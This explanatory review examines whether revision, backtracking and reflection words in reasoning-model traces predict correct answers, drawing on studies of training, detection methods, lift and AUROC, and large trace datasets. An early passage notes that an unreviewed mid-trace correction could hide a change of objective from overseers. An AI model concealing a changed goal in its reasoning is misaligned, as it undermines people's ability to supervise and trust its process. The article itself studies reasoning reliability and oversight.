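# Whether self-correction and backtracking in reasoning traces predict correct answers

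## What a reasoning trace is and how revision in it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments), and it often reads more like someone thinking aloud than a finished solution. The model may try a method, break off with "wait", redo a sum, then drop the method and start over. Researchers disagree about whether such revision is a sign of care, a sign of trouble, or mostly makes no difference to the final answer.

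The disagreement matters most to people who cannot check the answer themselves, such as a user who asks a model about tax law or an engineer who supervises more machine-written code than anyone could read. They have little besides the answer and the trace, and they want to know whether the trace indicates how far to trust the answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) adds that the question matters for oversight, because a readable trace lets a person supervise the process behind an output as well as the output, and a mid-trace correction that nobody reviews could hide a change of objective.

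### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the question and everything it has written so far. A reasoning model writes its trace between two tags and then writes the answer, so the answer depends on the trace. Revision is visible because the model cannot delete what it has written, so a mistake stays in the text and any correction has to come after it.

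*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the best-known way of training such a model. DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model and had it write 16 outputs for each question. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases, and gave correct results an outcome reward, meaning one that depends only on whether the final answer is right. A second reward of equal weight went to outputs that kept their working inside the tags. DeepSeek placed no other constraint on what the working contained. It called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

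The training algorithm gives each output an advantage by comparing it with the other outputs for the same question. The advantage is the output's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right, and we ignore the tag reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training applies each output's advantage equally to all its tokens, including words like "wait", which makes the tokens in right outputs more likely and those in wrong outputs less likely.

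So the reward doesn't depend on whether an output contains "wait". The word can become more common during training because outputs that contain it tend to score higher than other outputs for the same prompt, but it can also spread for reasons unrelated to correctness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found one such reason in the training algorithm, which divides each output's contribution by its length. A wrong output of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong output of 1,000 tokens gets. This weaker penalty favors long wrong outputs, which have more room for reflective wording. Growth in reflective wording during training is thus weak evidence that the wording helps.

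Unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the released DeepSeek-R1 was first trained on thousands of examples of conversational thinking and was also rewarded for keeping its trace in one language, which directly affects wording. The engineers also made smaller "distilled" models by training existing ones to imitate about 800,000 examples. A distilled model learned to write "wait" from those examples. Much of the research on revision uses these distilled models because they are small and public.

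### An invented trace

The following trace is made up and much shorter than a real one. The question is how many pencils remain after a school buys 15 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 7 to each of 23 pupils.

1. Work in boxes: each pupil gets 7/12 of a box, about 0.58.
2. 23 × 0.58 is about 13.3 boxes, but the rounding will spoil the answer.
3. Count single pencils instead: 15 × 12 = 180.
4. Wait, is 180 right? 10 × 12 = 120 and 5 × 12 = 60. Yes, 180.
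5. The pupils get 23 × 7 = 141.
6. No, 20 × 7 = 140 and 3 × 7 = 21, so they get 161.
7. 180 − 161 = 19, so maybe 19 pencils remain.

Revision covers any point where a trace expresses doubt about earlier work, rechecks it, corrects it or abandons it. This trace has three revisions. It backtracks between lines 2 and 3, where it drops the calculation in boxes and returns to the original question. Line 4 is confirmatory reflection because it rechecks 180 and leaves it unchanged. Line 6 is self-correction because it replaces 141 with 161. Self-correction includes any replacement, whether or not the new figure is right, so a line that changed 161 to 141 would also count.

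"Wait" in line 4 is a reflection token, a word that often begins a reconsideration. Other examples are "hmm" and "alternatively". "Maybe" in line 7 is hedging. It expresses doubt but does not begin a reconsideration. Trace length is the number of tokens, words or characters in the trace.

The abandoned approach was not wrong, incidentally. With exact fractions, the calculation in boxes also gives 19 pencils.

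### Three ways of detecting revision

The simplest way to detect reflection is to search a trace for words on a list. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) marks a trace as reflective if it contains any of 17 terms: "wait", "try again", and three forms each of the verbs check, think, consider, examine and evaluate (such as "recheck", "re-check" and "check again"). In a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, "wait" made up about 97.2% of the reflections the list caught. The model had 1.5 billion parameters. The figure doesn't cover all reflection, since the list omits phrases such as "hold on" and "hmm".

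Researchers disagree on whether to count "wait". Liu and colleagues left it off their list of 15 terms because it produced too many false positives. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) points out that it is also missing from the published lexicon of SELFDOUBT, a monitor that compares hedging words with verifying words. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) do count it, and their 13 keywords also include "but", "however" and "check". By that count, one solution of 9,713 tokens contained 115 reflection tokens. The keywords they report for another model, GPT-OSS-20B, include "maybe", which is a hedge.

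Raw counts also grow with trace length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that ten reflective words became five to seven times as frequent over training, but *Inherited, Not Invented* notes that these counts are not adjusted for length. Liu and colleagues found that correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 4,965 characters on a set of mathematics questions, eight times the average of 621 for the model it was trained from. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, but the number of reflective words per page may hardly have changed.

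Keywords detect reflection imperfectly. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a list of four ("wait", "let me check", "double-check" and "alternatively") with a second language model's labels on 28,413 steps from 1,000 traces. The two methods agreed on 87.3% of steps, but most steps contain no reflection, so a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on about 83%. The second model marked 64.8% of the steps that the keywords flagged, and the keywords flagged only 59.0% of the steps that the second model marked. Part of the disagreement arose because the second model marked only the first step of each stretch of reflection, while the keyword method flagged every occurrence. The rest came partly from phrases missing from the list, such as "Hold on, is that right?", and from rechecks that contained no special phrase. In an example from *Revisiting Anthropomorphic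 Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the researchers blocked a model from writing reflection words, and it still found a contradiction, reread the problem and revised its solution.

Marker words are also unreliable for identifying the type of revision. *Steering the Teacher* (2026) sorts markers into families and puts "wait" and "no" under backtracking. In the invented trace, this grouping would label the confirmatory check in line 4 as backtracking and miss the real backtracking between lines 2 and 3.

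One remedy is to have a second model read the trace, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro first select traces that contain a cue word, then have OpenAI's GPT-4o decide whether each one also contains a "material revision", meaning that it rejects an idea, changes method or candidate answer, or resolves a contradiction. Doubtful cases count as no revision. On MATH-500, the judge's agreement with a majority of human labellers reached a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under this strict rule, about 6.31% of more than a million traces contained a revision, whereas Zhu and colleagues report reflection in nearly all of their distilled model's traces. The cue-word filter misses revisions made without a cue word, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge.

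*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a trace's text is review rather than how many times review occurs. The researchers cut each trace into chunks, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labels each chunk as progress or review, where review covers any rereading, checking or rewinding that does not advance the work. They also labelled 30 long traces by hand and found about 90% agreement with the model. It mistakenly labelled 10.2% of the text as progress when the humans had labelled it review, and made the opposite mistake on 1.2%. The humans labelled close to two thirds of the text as review.

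Judges also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues show one calling a solution reflective because it tried 496, saw that 3 does not divide it, and moved on to 492, which is ordinary search. A keyword list wrongly flagged another solution because its procedure was to increase a number "and check again". Liu and colleagues therefore checked each method against the other. Long traces are also harder to judge. *ConCISE* (2025) reports that its judge was reliable on traces of moderate length, but for one comparison all traces over 3,000 tokens were annotated by hand.

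The third method turns the trace into a graph. Feng and colleagues have Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw one node for each distinct step, with an arrow from one step to another only where the later step uses the earlier one. A new attempt therefore branches from the step it builds on, not from the dead end before it. The model colours failed attempts differently from successful steps, and the share of failed nodes is the failed-step fraction. An attempt counts as failed if it was abandoned, whether or not it was correct. A trace can therefore reach a wrong answer with every node marked successful, and a sound idea can sit on a failed branch, as the boxes do in the invented trace.

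The methods give these results for the invented trace, which contains three revisions. The rows for judges and the graph assume that the second model follows its instructions without error.

| Detector | What it picks out | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords of Liu and colleagues | nothing | 0 |
| Keywords of Zhu and colleagues | "wait" (line 4) | 1 |
| Main keywords of Yu and colleagues | "but" (2), "wait" (4) | 2 |
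| Yu and colleagues' keywords for GPT-OSS-20B | "but" (2), "wait" (4), "maybe" (7) | 3 |
| Judge that counts every revision | lines 3, 4 and 6 | 3 |
| Judge that counts only material revisions | lines 3 and 6 | 2 |
| Graph of steps | lines 1 and 2, as one abandoned branch | 1 |

Two of the detectors give a total of three, but the keyword list reaches that total by counting a hedge and missing the self-correction. None of the four keyword lists matches line 6, the only place where the trace repairs an error. The graph row is the least certain because a model might also colour line 5 as a failed attempt. With one node for the question and one for each line, the failed-step fraction is 3/8 if it does and 2/8 if it does not.

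### Lift and AUROC

Once a detector has labelled the traces, the simplest way to relate revision to correctness is to calculate lift, which is accuracy when a feature is present minus accuracy when it is absent. For example, 40 of 100 traces might contain a revision. If 24 of those 40 end in a correct answer (60%) and 46 of the other 60 do (77%), the lift of revision is −17 percentage points.

That figure may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than revision itself. Suppose the 100 traces answer two questions, 50 traces each. On the easy question, 9 of the 10 traces with a revision are right, as are 36 of the 40 without one, so accuracy is 90% either way. On the hard question, 15 of the 30 traces with a revision are right, as are 10 of the 20 without one, so accuracy is 50% either way. The totals are the same as before, but the lift within each question is zero. The overall difference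 arises because the hard question has more traces with revisions and more wrong answers. A same-question comparison removes this effect by comparing several traces by one model on one question, which holds difficulty fixed.

Lift only works for a feature that is either present or absent. For a score that varies, such as the number of "wait"s, researchers mostly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two correct traces contain 1 and 4 "wait"s, two wrong traces contain 3 and 9, and the score ranks traces with fewer "wait"s higher. There are four ways to pair a correct trace with a wrong one, and the score ranks the correct trace higher in all of them except the pair with 4 and 3 "wait"s, so the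 AUROC is 0.75. Ranking traces with more "wait"s higher would give 0.25.

AUROC values vary widely in practice. Yan and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model's answers to school-level arithmetic problems were right. The probes' AUROC was 0.85 on one distilled model and 0.56, little better than guessing, on another reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

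Question difficulty can inflate an AUROC just as it can distort lift, because a score that only detects hard questions will rank traces fairly well across a set of mixed difficulty. Such a score is still useful to someone with a single answer, who should trust that answer less if the question was probably too hard for the model. But it doesn't help in choosing among 16 answers to the same question.

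## The view that traces which argue with themselves are more accurate

Some researchers expect an answer to be more reliable when the trace behind it contains doubts, checks and changes of approach. A model that rechecks its working can catch an early error that would otherwise carry through to its answer. Much of the interest in this idea comes from an observation DeepSeek made while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

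### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* includes part of a trace from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. DeepSeek saw this as a sign that a model can learn to rethink its work without anyone teaching it how.

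During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

None of this shows that rethinking made the answers better. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and output length jumped. The spikes in "wait" came at around the time the model gained room to write more. The printed example is also weak evidence because it stops before the final answer, and up to that point the second attempt only repeats the squaring step from the first.

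### Behaviours that help a model learn

Firmer evidence came from an experiment on two small base models (models with only general pretraining). In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning (training by reward), Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

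Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to what the models wrote before this training began. They had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours:

- verification, where the model checks a result;
- backtracking, where it drops an approach after finding an error;
- subgoal setting, where it splits the problem into smaller ones;
- backward chaining, where it works back from the target.

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A Llama with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked. These differences matter because reward can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces.

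To test the explanation, the researchers trained the models on examples of the missing behaviours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, and each model trained on 1,000 of them before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Two control groups, one trained on empty traces and the other on placeholder tokens as long as the real traces, reached only 30–35% accuracy, so extra length alone did not help. When the examples displayed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two less common.

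Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on examples that showed the four behaviours but always ended in a wrong answer. Llama did as well after this training as after training on correct solutions, so it can't have gained by copying correct answers. In another experiment, they took the examples from ordinary mathematical web pages instead of Countdown. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on pages rich in the four behaviours, but improved little after training on pages that mostly lacked them.

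These results are good evidence that backtracking and verification help a model learn. They are much weaker evidence about which of its traces to trust, because the experiments measured a model's accuracy after training and did not compare its right traces with its wrong ones. The traces in the set of wrong solutions also check and backtrack, but still fail. Qwen also became less explicit as it improved. Early in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it mostly tried one combination after another without comment.

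### Traces as discussions

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) state this view most fully in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They argue that reasoning models do well because their traces simulate a discussion between different points of view, and that longer reasoning alone does not explain the improvement.

Kim and colleagues base part of their argument on research about people. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for use in argument with others. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which groups outperform individuals on reasoning tasks, and studies in which diverse views help more when the dissent is sincere. The comparison is limited because groups do better partly by pooling information that no member had alone, while a single model that writes both sides of an argument draws on the same knowledge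 for each.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models trained to follow instructions but not to write long traces. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four conversational behaviours in every trace. They then compared each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family on the same problems, adjusting for trace length, so neither harder problems nor longer traces could explain the differences. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that contained each behaviour more than once.

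| Behaviour | What counts | DeepSeek-R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B minus Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | the trace asks a question and later answers it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | the trace moves to a different idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right..." | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | the trace combines views that had seemed to conflict | +19.1 | +34.4 |

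The differences are large, except that the DeepSeek figure for conflict of perspectives, the behaviour closest to a trace arguing with itself, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second set of labels, from a scheme the sociologist Robert Bales devised for human groups, complicates this. DeepSeek-R1's traces were 16.2 points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to show "negative" roles, which cover disagreement and antagonism but also plain uncertainty.

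The judge was probably not counting arguments, either. In one Countdown trace, the model listed four combinations and noted that each missed the target. Gemini counted four conflicts of perspective in that trace, though most people would call it trial and error.

Kim and colleagues also had Gemini identify the separate "voices" in each trace and infer a personality for each. Gemini found five voices in one chemistry trace, including a sceptical checker. Across all the traces, the voices in reasoning models' traces differed more from one another in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in ordinary models' traces. To test the method, Gemini estimated the number of speakers in 1,196 human debates with the names removed, and its estimates closely followed the true numbers. But a reasoning trace has no true number of speakers to check against. Kim and colleagues also instructed Gemini to treat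 words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" as signs of a new voice, so the number of voices is partly a count of reflection tokens.

### How much of the accuracy gap the behaviours explain

Kim and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage over ordinary models came through the behaviours. The method multiplies an estimate of how much more often reasoning models show a behaviour by an estimate of how strongly that behaviour is associated with correct answers. For example, if reasoning models' traces contain two more self-directed questions each, and each extra question is associated with one more point of accuracy, that behaviour accounts for two points of the gap.

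The total advantage was 26 percentage points. Conversational behaviours and Bales's roles accounted for 7 points directly and about 1 more by encouraging the four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues had studied. Another 6 points were not explained by anything the researchers had measured. These figures add up to only 14, although the formula defines the total as their sum. Trace length, which the analysis adjusts for, may account for some of the rest.

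Verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining accounted for almost nothing on their own. That makes this study hard to combine with the Countdown training experiments, but the measurement may be at fault. Kim and colleagues reused the instructions that Gandhi and colleagues wrote for Countdown, where verification means comparing a result with the target number. A chemistry question has no target number, so the judge may have missed most of the checking in chemistry traces.

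Even if every estimate is right, the analysis explains only why one kind of model beats another. A user with two traces from the same model on the same problem wants to know whether the more argumentative one is more likely to be right. The study can't be used to test this because each model wrote only one trace per problem.

The second estimate in the analysis, of the link between behaviour and accuracy, pools all six models. The equation has a term that separates reasoning models from ordinary ones, but none for the individual model. Suppose 10 of an ordinary model's 100 traces contain self-questioning, and half its answers are right with or without it. For a stronger ordinary model, 30 of 100 traces contain self-questioning, and 70% of answers are right with or without it. In the combined data, 65% of the traces with self-questioning are right, against 59% of the others, even though self-questioning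 doesn't predict accuracy within either model.

The equation also doesn't control for the individual problem, which probably biases the result against the view. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained more conflicts on hard material, averaging about 6 per trace on one set of graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false logic. Hard problems also produce more wrong answers, so a real benefit from arguing could look smaller than it is or not show up at all.

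### Making a model more conversational

Correlations like these don't show whether the behaviour has any effect, so Kim and colleagues tried to change it directly in an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features. From 32,768 features they picked one that responds to words such as "Oh!" and that another model had described as a marker of surprise, realization or acknowledgment. They then steered the model by adding this feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, at every token.

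On 1,024 Countdown puzzles, the model's accuracy was 27.1% without steering. It rose to 54.8% when the researchers added the feature and fell to 23.8% when they subtracted it. Adding the feature also produced about six more verifications per trace and about one more instance of backtracking. Other features had less effect. Accuracy was only about 4 points higher with randomly chosen conversational features than with randomly chosen non-conversational ones, so most of the gain seems to come from this particular feature rather than from conversational style in general.

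This is the study's most striking result, but its meaning is less clear than it looks from the numbers. In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unsteered model wrote a short, confident paragraph that relied on numbers not in the puzzle, such as 2.5. The steered model wrote "wait" repeatedly, tried many combinations and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

The steered trace begins "Okay, so I have this problem", much like the conversational traces DeepSeek used as training examples. If this trace is typical, steering may mostly have returned the model to the long style of working it had learned, after the Countdown prompt had somehow led it to write a short one. That would fit the lopsided result, in which subtracting the feature lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. It would also mean that the extra accuracy came from a longer search and that the expressions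 of surprise were a by-product. Kim and colleagues adjusted their counts of behaviour for trace length, but not their accuracy figures. The experiment also covers only one small model and one type of puzzle, and other interventions on revision have had mixed results.

### Training on dialogue or monologue

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with the same kind of reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question answering and conflict became more common during training, although the reward did not directly favour either.

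They then compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. A larger model solved 600 puzzles twice, once as a dialogue between two to four invented characters and once as a single voice working step by step. All the solutions were correct. One copy of Qwen learned from the dialogues and another from the monologues before both went through reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the dialogue version reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%, though the two eventually converged. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gap widened. After 150 steps, the dialogue version was at 40%, while the monologue version had levelled off at around 18%.

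Since both versions saw the same puzzles and answers, the form of the working must account for the difference. But the dialogues differed from the monologues in more than the number of speakers. The characters question and correct one another, and one sample dialogue includes the line "Wait, let me recalculate". The sample monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it once at the end. The benefit could come from seeing errors and recoveries, regardless of how many speakers there are. The results of Gandhi and colleagues suggest this, because they raised the same Llama model to Qwen's level, about 60%, with examples that demonstrated behaviours such as backtracking without using characters. The two studies trained on different examples, so the comparison is only rough.

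The effect may extend beyond arithmetic. When Kim and colleagues trained models to judge whether political claims were true, those that had first learned from Countdown dialogues improved faster than those that had received no preparation. That comparison doesn't show that dialogue is better than monologue.

### Changing course without words

If changing course itself improves accuracy, it should do so even in a model that writes no trace, where "wait" can't be a stylistic habit. Cui and Ye (2026) studied such a model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn-0125, in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. Before answering, it repeatedly passes its internal state through the same four layers. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, so a researcher can stop after any pass and read the answer the model would give.

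Cui and Ye gave the model 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, shuffled the options 25 times and followed the model through 30 passes. On a question about how scientists classify starfish, the model first leaned towards "fish" and then moved to the correct answer, "echinoderm". The researchers counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option later did the same and became the final answer. They call this backtracking, though it is closer to self-correction, since one answer replaces another.

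Reversals occurred in 32% of runs, and those runs had 34% higher accuracy than the rest. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. The 34% is more plausibly a relative difference, which would mean runs without a reversal were right about 39% of the time. A difference of 34 percentage points would put them at 18%, which is worse than guessing.

In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option whose meaning was closest to the question, as "fish" is to "starfish". The other two wrong options account for the remaining 22% and 6%, which leaves no reversals away from a correct answer. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer or Cui and Ye left those cases out, in which case the breakdown doesn't show the harm that reversals can do.

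The result supports the idea that reconsidering can be part of how the model reaches its answer, not just a way of talking. But it comes from comparing different questions. Reversals may be most common on questions with one tempting wrong option, and those may differ in difficulty from questions that leave the model uncertain throughout. Nearly half of the reversals ended on a wrong answer, so a user who saw one would have learned only that the answer was somewhat more likely to be right than this model's usual answers.

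### When a useful habit is a poor signal

Most of the experiments that support this view use Countdown, a task that suits it unusually well. A model can check any attempt by doing the arithmetic and comparing the result with the target, so it can tell when to abandon an approach. A model answering a question about tax law has no such test and has to judge its work with the same knowledge that may have caused an error. Gandhi and colleagues themselves expect the most useful behaviours to vary by task.

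Even in Countdown, a habit that raises a model's overall accuracy could be more common in its wrong traces. A model that can backtrack will solve puzzles that it would otherwise miss, but it can stop as soon as it reaches the target. If it is lucky, it might do so on the second attempt. Otherwise, it might keep trying combinations until it gives up or reaches the token limit, which was 1,024 in the training runs of Gandhi and colleagues. That failed trace would contain more backtracking than the successful one.

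In the trace where Gemini counted four conflicts among four failed sums, the model tried eight combinations in all and then suggested that the puzzle "might be impossible with the given numbers". Later in the same training run, perspective shifts became less common because the model could reach its answers with fewer of them.

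## The view that revision is a symptom of failing reasoning

If failed Countdown traces can contain more backtracking than successful ones, the same may be true of reasoning in general. Some researchers therefore treat a revision as a sign that the answer may be wrong, even if the revision is useful within the trace.

### How a helpful revision can be a bad sign

According to this view, a model mostly revises after it reaches a contradiction or an implausible number, or when its method stops making progress. Traces with these problems are also the most likely to end in a wrong answer, because the question may be too hard for the model, the trace may contain other mistakes, and the correction may itself be wrong. Traces with revisions can therefore be correct less often than traces without them, even if revising helps.

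Suppose a model writes 100 traces. Sixty run smoothly, and 54 of those (90%) end in a right answer. The other 40 run into trouble. Without revision, 8 of the 40 would be right, but the model revises all of them and gets 20 right. Revision has raised accuracy in the troubled traces from 20% to 50%, yet its lift is −40 points because 90% of the smooth traces are right. Similarly, people in hospital are less healthy than people outside it, even though treatment helps them.

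Under this view, revision is evidence that the reasoning is failing, though it can still be useful. This holds only if the model revises in response to a problem, so a "wait" written out of habit is not evidence of failure. Revision should also be weaker evidence of failure on tasks such as Countdown, where the model can test a repair.

### A million traces

The largest body of evidence comes from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, separately on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free one car. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 50 training steps. Each of the 20 checkpoints wrote eight traces per question at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. The questions were 130 crossword clues, 500 mathematics problems and 500 Rush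 Hour boards, for a total of 723,200 traces. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, added 320,000 more on mathematics.

The researchers use "shift" for a material revision that comes with a cue such as "wait". They told the people checking their judge's labels to ignore small arithmetic fixes and look for a change of method, so a shift is closer to backtracking than to a corrected sum. These people checked only 20 traces, and pairs of them agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.42).

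| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −38 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −18 |
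| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% | −32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 20.4% | 54.3% | −34 |

On mathematics, every model was less accurate when its trace contained a shift. To control for difficulty, the researchers fitted a regression that gives each question its own baseline, which approximates comparing traces with and without shifts on the same question. The accuracy gap shrank from 18 points to 8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 38 to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18 to 5 for Llama. All three remaining gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

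More than half of each raw gap therefore arose because shifts were more common on some questions than on others. The rest would be expected if shifts are a symptom of failing reasoning, since one trace can run into trouble on a question that another trace answers smoothly.

On crosswords, by contrast, traces with a shift were more accurate, but with the clue held fixed, the advantage fell to 3 points, which could easily be chance. A cryptic clue states how many letters the answer has, and its wordplay must account for every one, so the model can test a candidate answer. The prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" when a candidate failed, explain the failure and try another reading. Higher accuracy with a shift would fit the idea that revision is a better sign where repairs are easy to test, but GPT-4o's crossword traces were less accurate with a shift at all five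 temperatures the researchers tried.

Rush Hour provides no evidence either way because the model solved almost none of the boards. But more than four fifths of the small model's shifts came from Rush Hour, so it dominates the paper's pooled comparison of 2.57% with 16.44%.

### The search for an "Aha!" moment

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for the kind of event that DeepSeek's "aha moment" seemed to illustrate, where a model suddenly finds its way through a problem that had defeated it. Their definition applies to one question at one checkpoint and has three conditions:

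- every earlier checkpoint mostly failed on the question;
- earlier checkpoints rarely shifted on it;
- at this checkpoint, traces with a shift are right more often than traces overall.

Such events were rare. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that between 0.45% and 2.80% of question–checkpoint pairs qualified, depending on how strictly they set the limits on earlier success and earlier shifts.

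Even these figures may be too high. In a related analysis of the mathematics traces, only 2.4% of those the detector flagged were right. The researchers apparently did not enforce the last condition there, since it would have kept accuracy at 12.5% or higher. Each qualifying pair has at most eight traces, and at least one of those with a shift must be right.

However, this rarity is weaker evidence about insight than it might seem. The definition requires a question that the model could not solve before and now sometimes can. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 31% to 35% during training, so there were few chances for such an event.

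### Training stage, temperature and uncertainty

An average over so many traces could hide conditions in which shifts are a good sign, but training stage does not seem to be one of them. At a temperature of 0.7, the lift stayed near zero or negative from the first checkpoint to the last, and shifts did not become more common. DeepSeek did report that its model used "wait" more often as training went on, but that model improved far more.

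Temperature made more difference, at least on crosswords. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. The table gives the raw lift in percentage points.

| Temperature | Crosswords, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +28.2 | −23.6 | −45.1 | −27.2 |
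| 0.05 | +25.4 | −18.6 | −34.1 | −14.8 |
| 0.3 | +16.3 | −23.0 | −32.9 | −17.4 |
| 0.7 | −4.5 | −11.8 | −30.4 | −17.7 |

The large crossword figures are based on little data. At a temperature of 0, the eight traces for a clue at one checkpoint should be almost identical, so the 197 traces with a shift may amount to about 25 distinct traces.

The mathematics results are more consistent. With the question held fixed, the two larger models were 4 to 8 points less accurate at every temperature when the trace contained a shift. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the controlled gap was 6 points at temperature 0.7. The paper's controlled figures for that model at lower temperatures are unusable because they equal the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift.

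The researchers also asked whether shifts help when a model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and averaged it over each trace. A shift was a clearer sign of a wrong answer when the model was less uncertain. Among the most uncertain fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without. Among the other four fifths, the gap was 22.9 points. Uncertain traces were right only about 20% of the time, against 36% for the others, which left less room for a gap. With the question held fixed, the gap among uncertain traces was no longer distinguishable from chance.

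The frequency of shifts fits the symptom view less well. If models revise because their reasoning is failing, uncertain traces should contain more shifts. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy roughly doubled the odds of a shift on crosswords but cut them by about 40% on mathematics. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro suggest that uncertain mathematics traces may wander without making a definite change of plan. Entropy may also miss the relevant kind of failure, since a model can find a contradiction while assigning high probability to each word it writes.

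The crossword results by entropy need particular caution. Across all 83,200 traces, that analysis gives a lift of −6.2 points, while the main results give +10.5 for the same number of traces. The four temperature results add up to the main figure, so the error is more likely to be in the entropy analysis.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference and not a mechanism for self-correction. The mathematics results support the first half of that claim. They can't establish the second, because a helpful revision could produce the same gap, as in the example of the 40 troubled traces. In fact, when the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B to reconsider, its accuracy on mathematics rose.

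### Small models and a truncated DeepSeek-R1

One objection is that the trained models were small and improved little. The mathematics prompt also stated a hard limit of 750 output tokens, and training used the same limit. A model that starts again halfway through such a short trace may run out of tokens, so some of the penalty could come from the limit. A reasoning model with tens of thousands of tokens has room for many more false starts.

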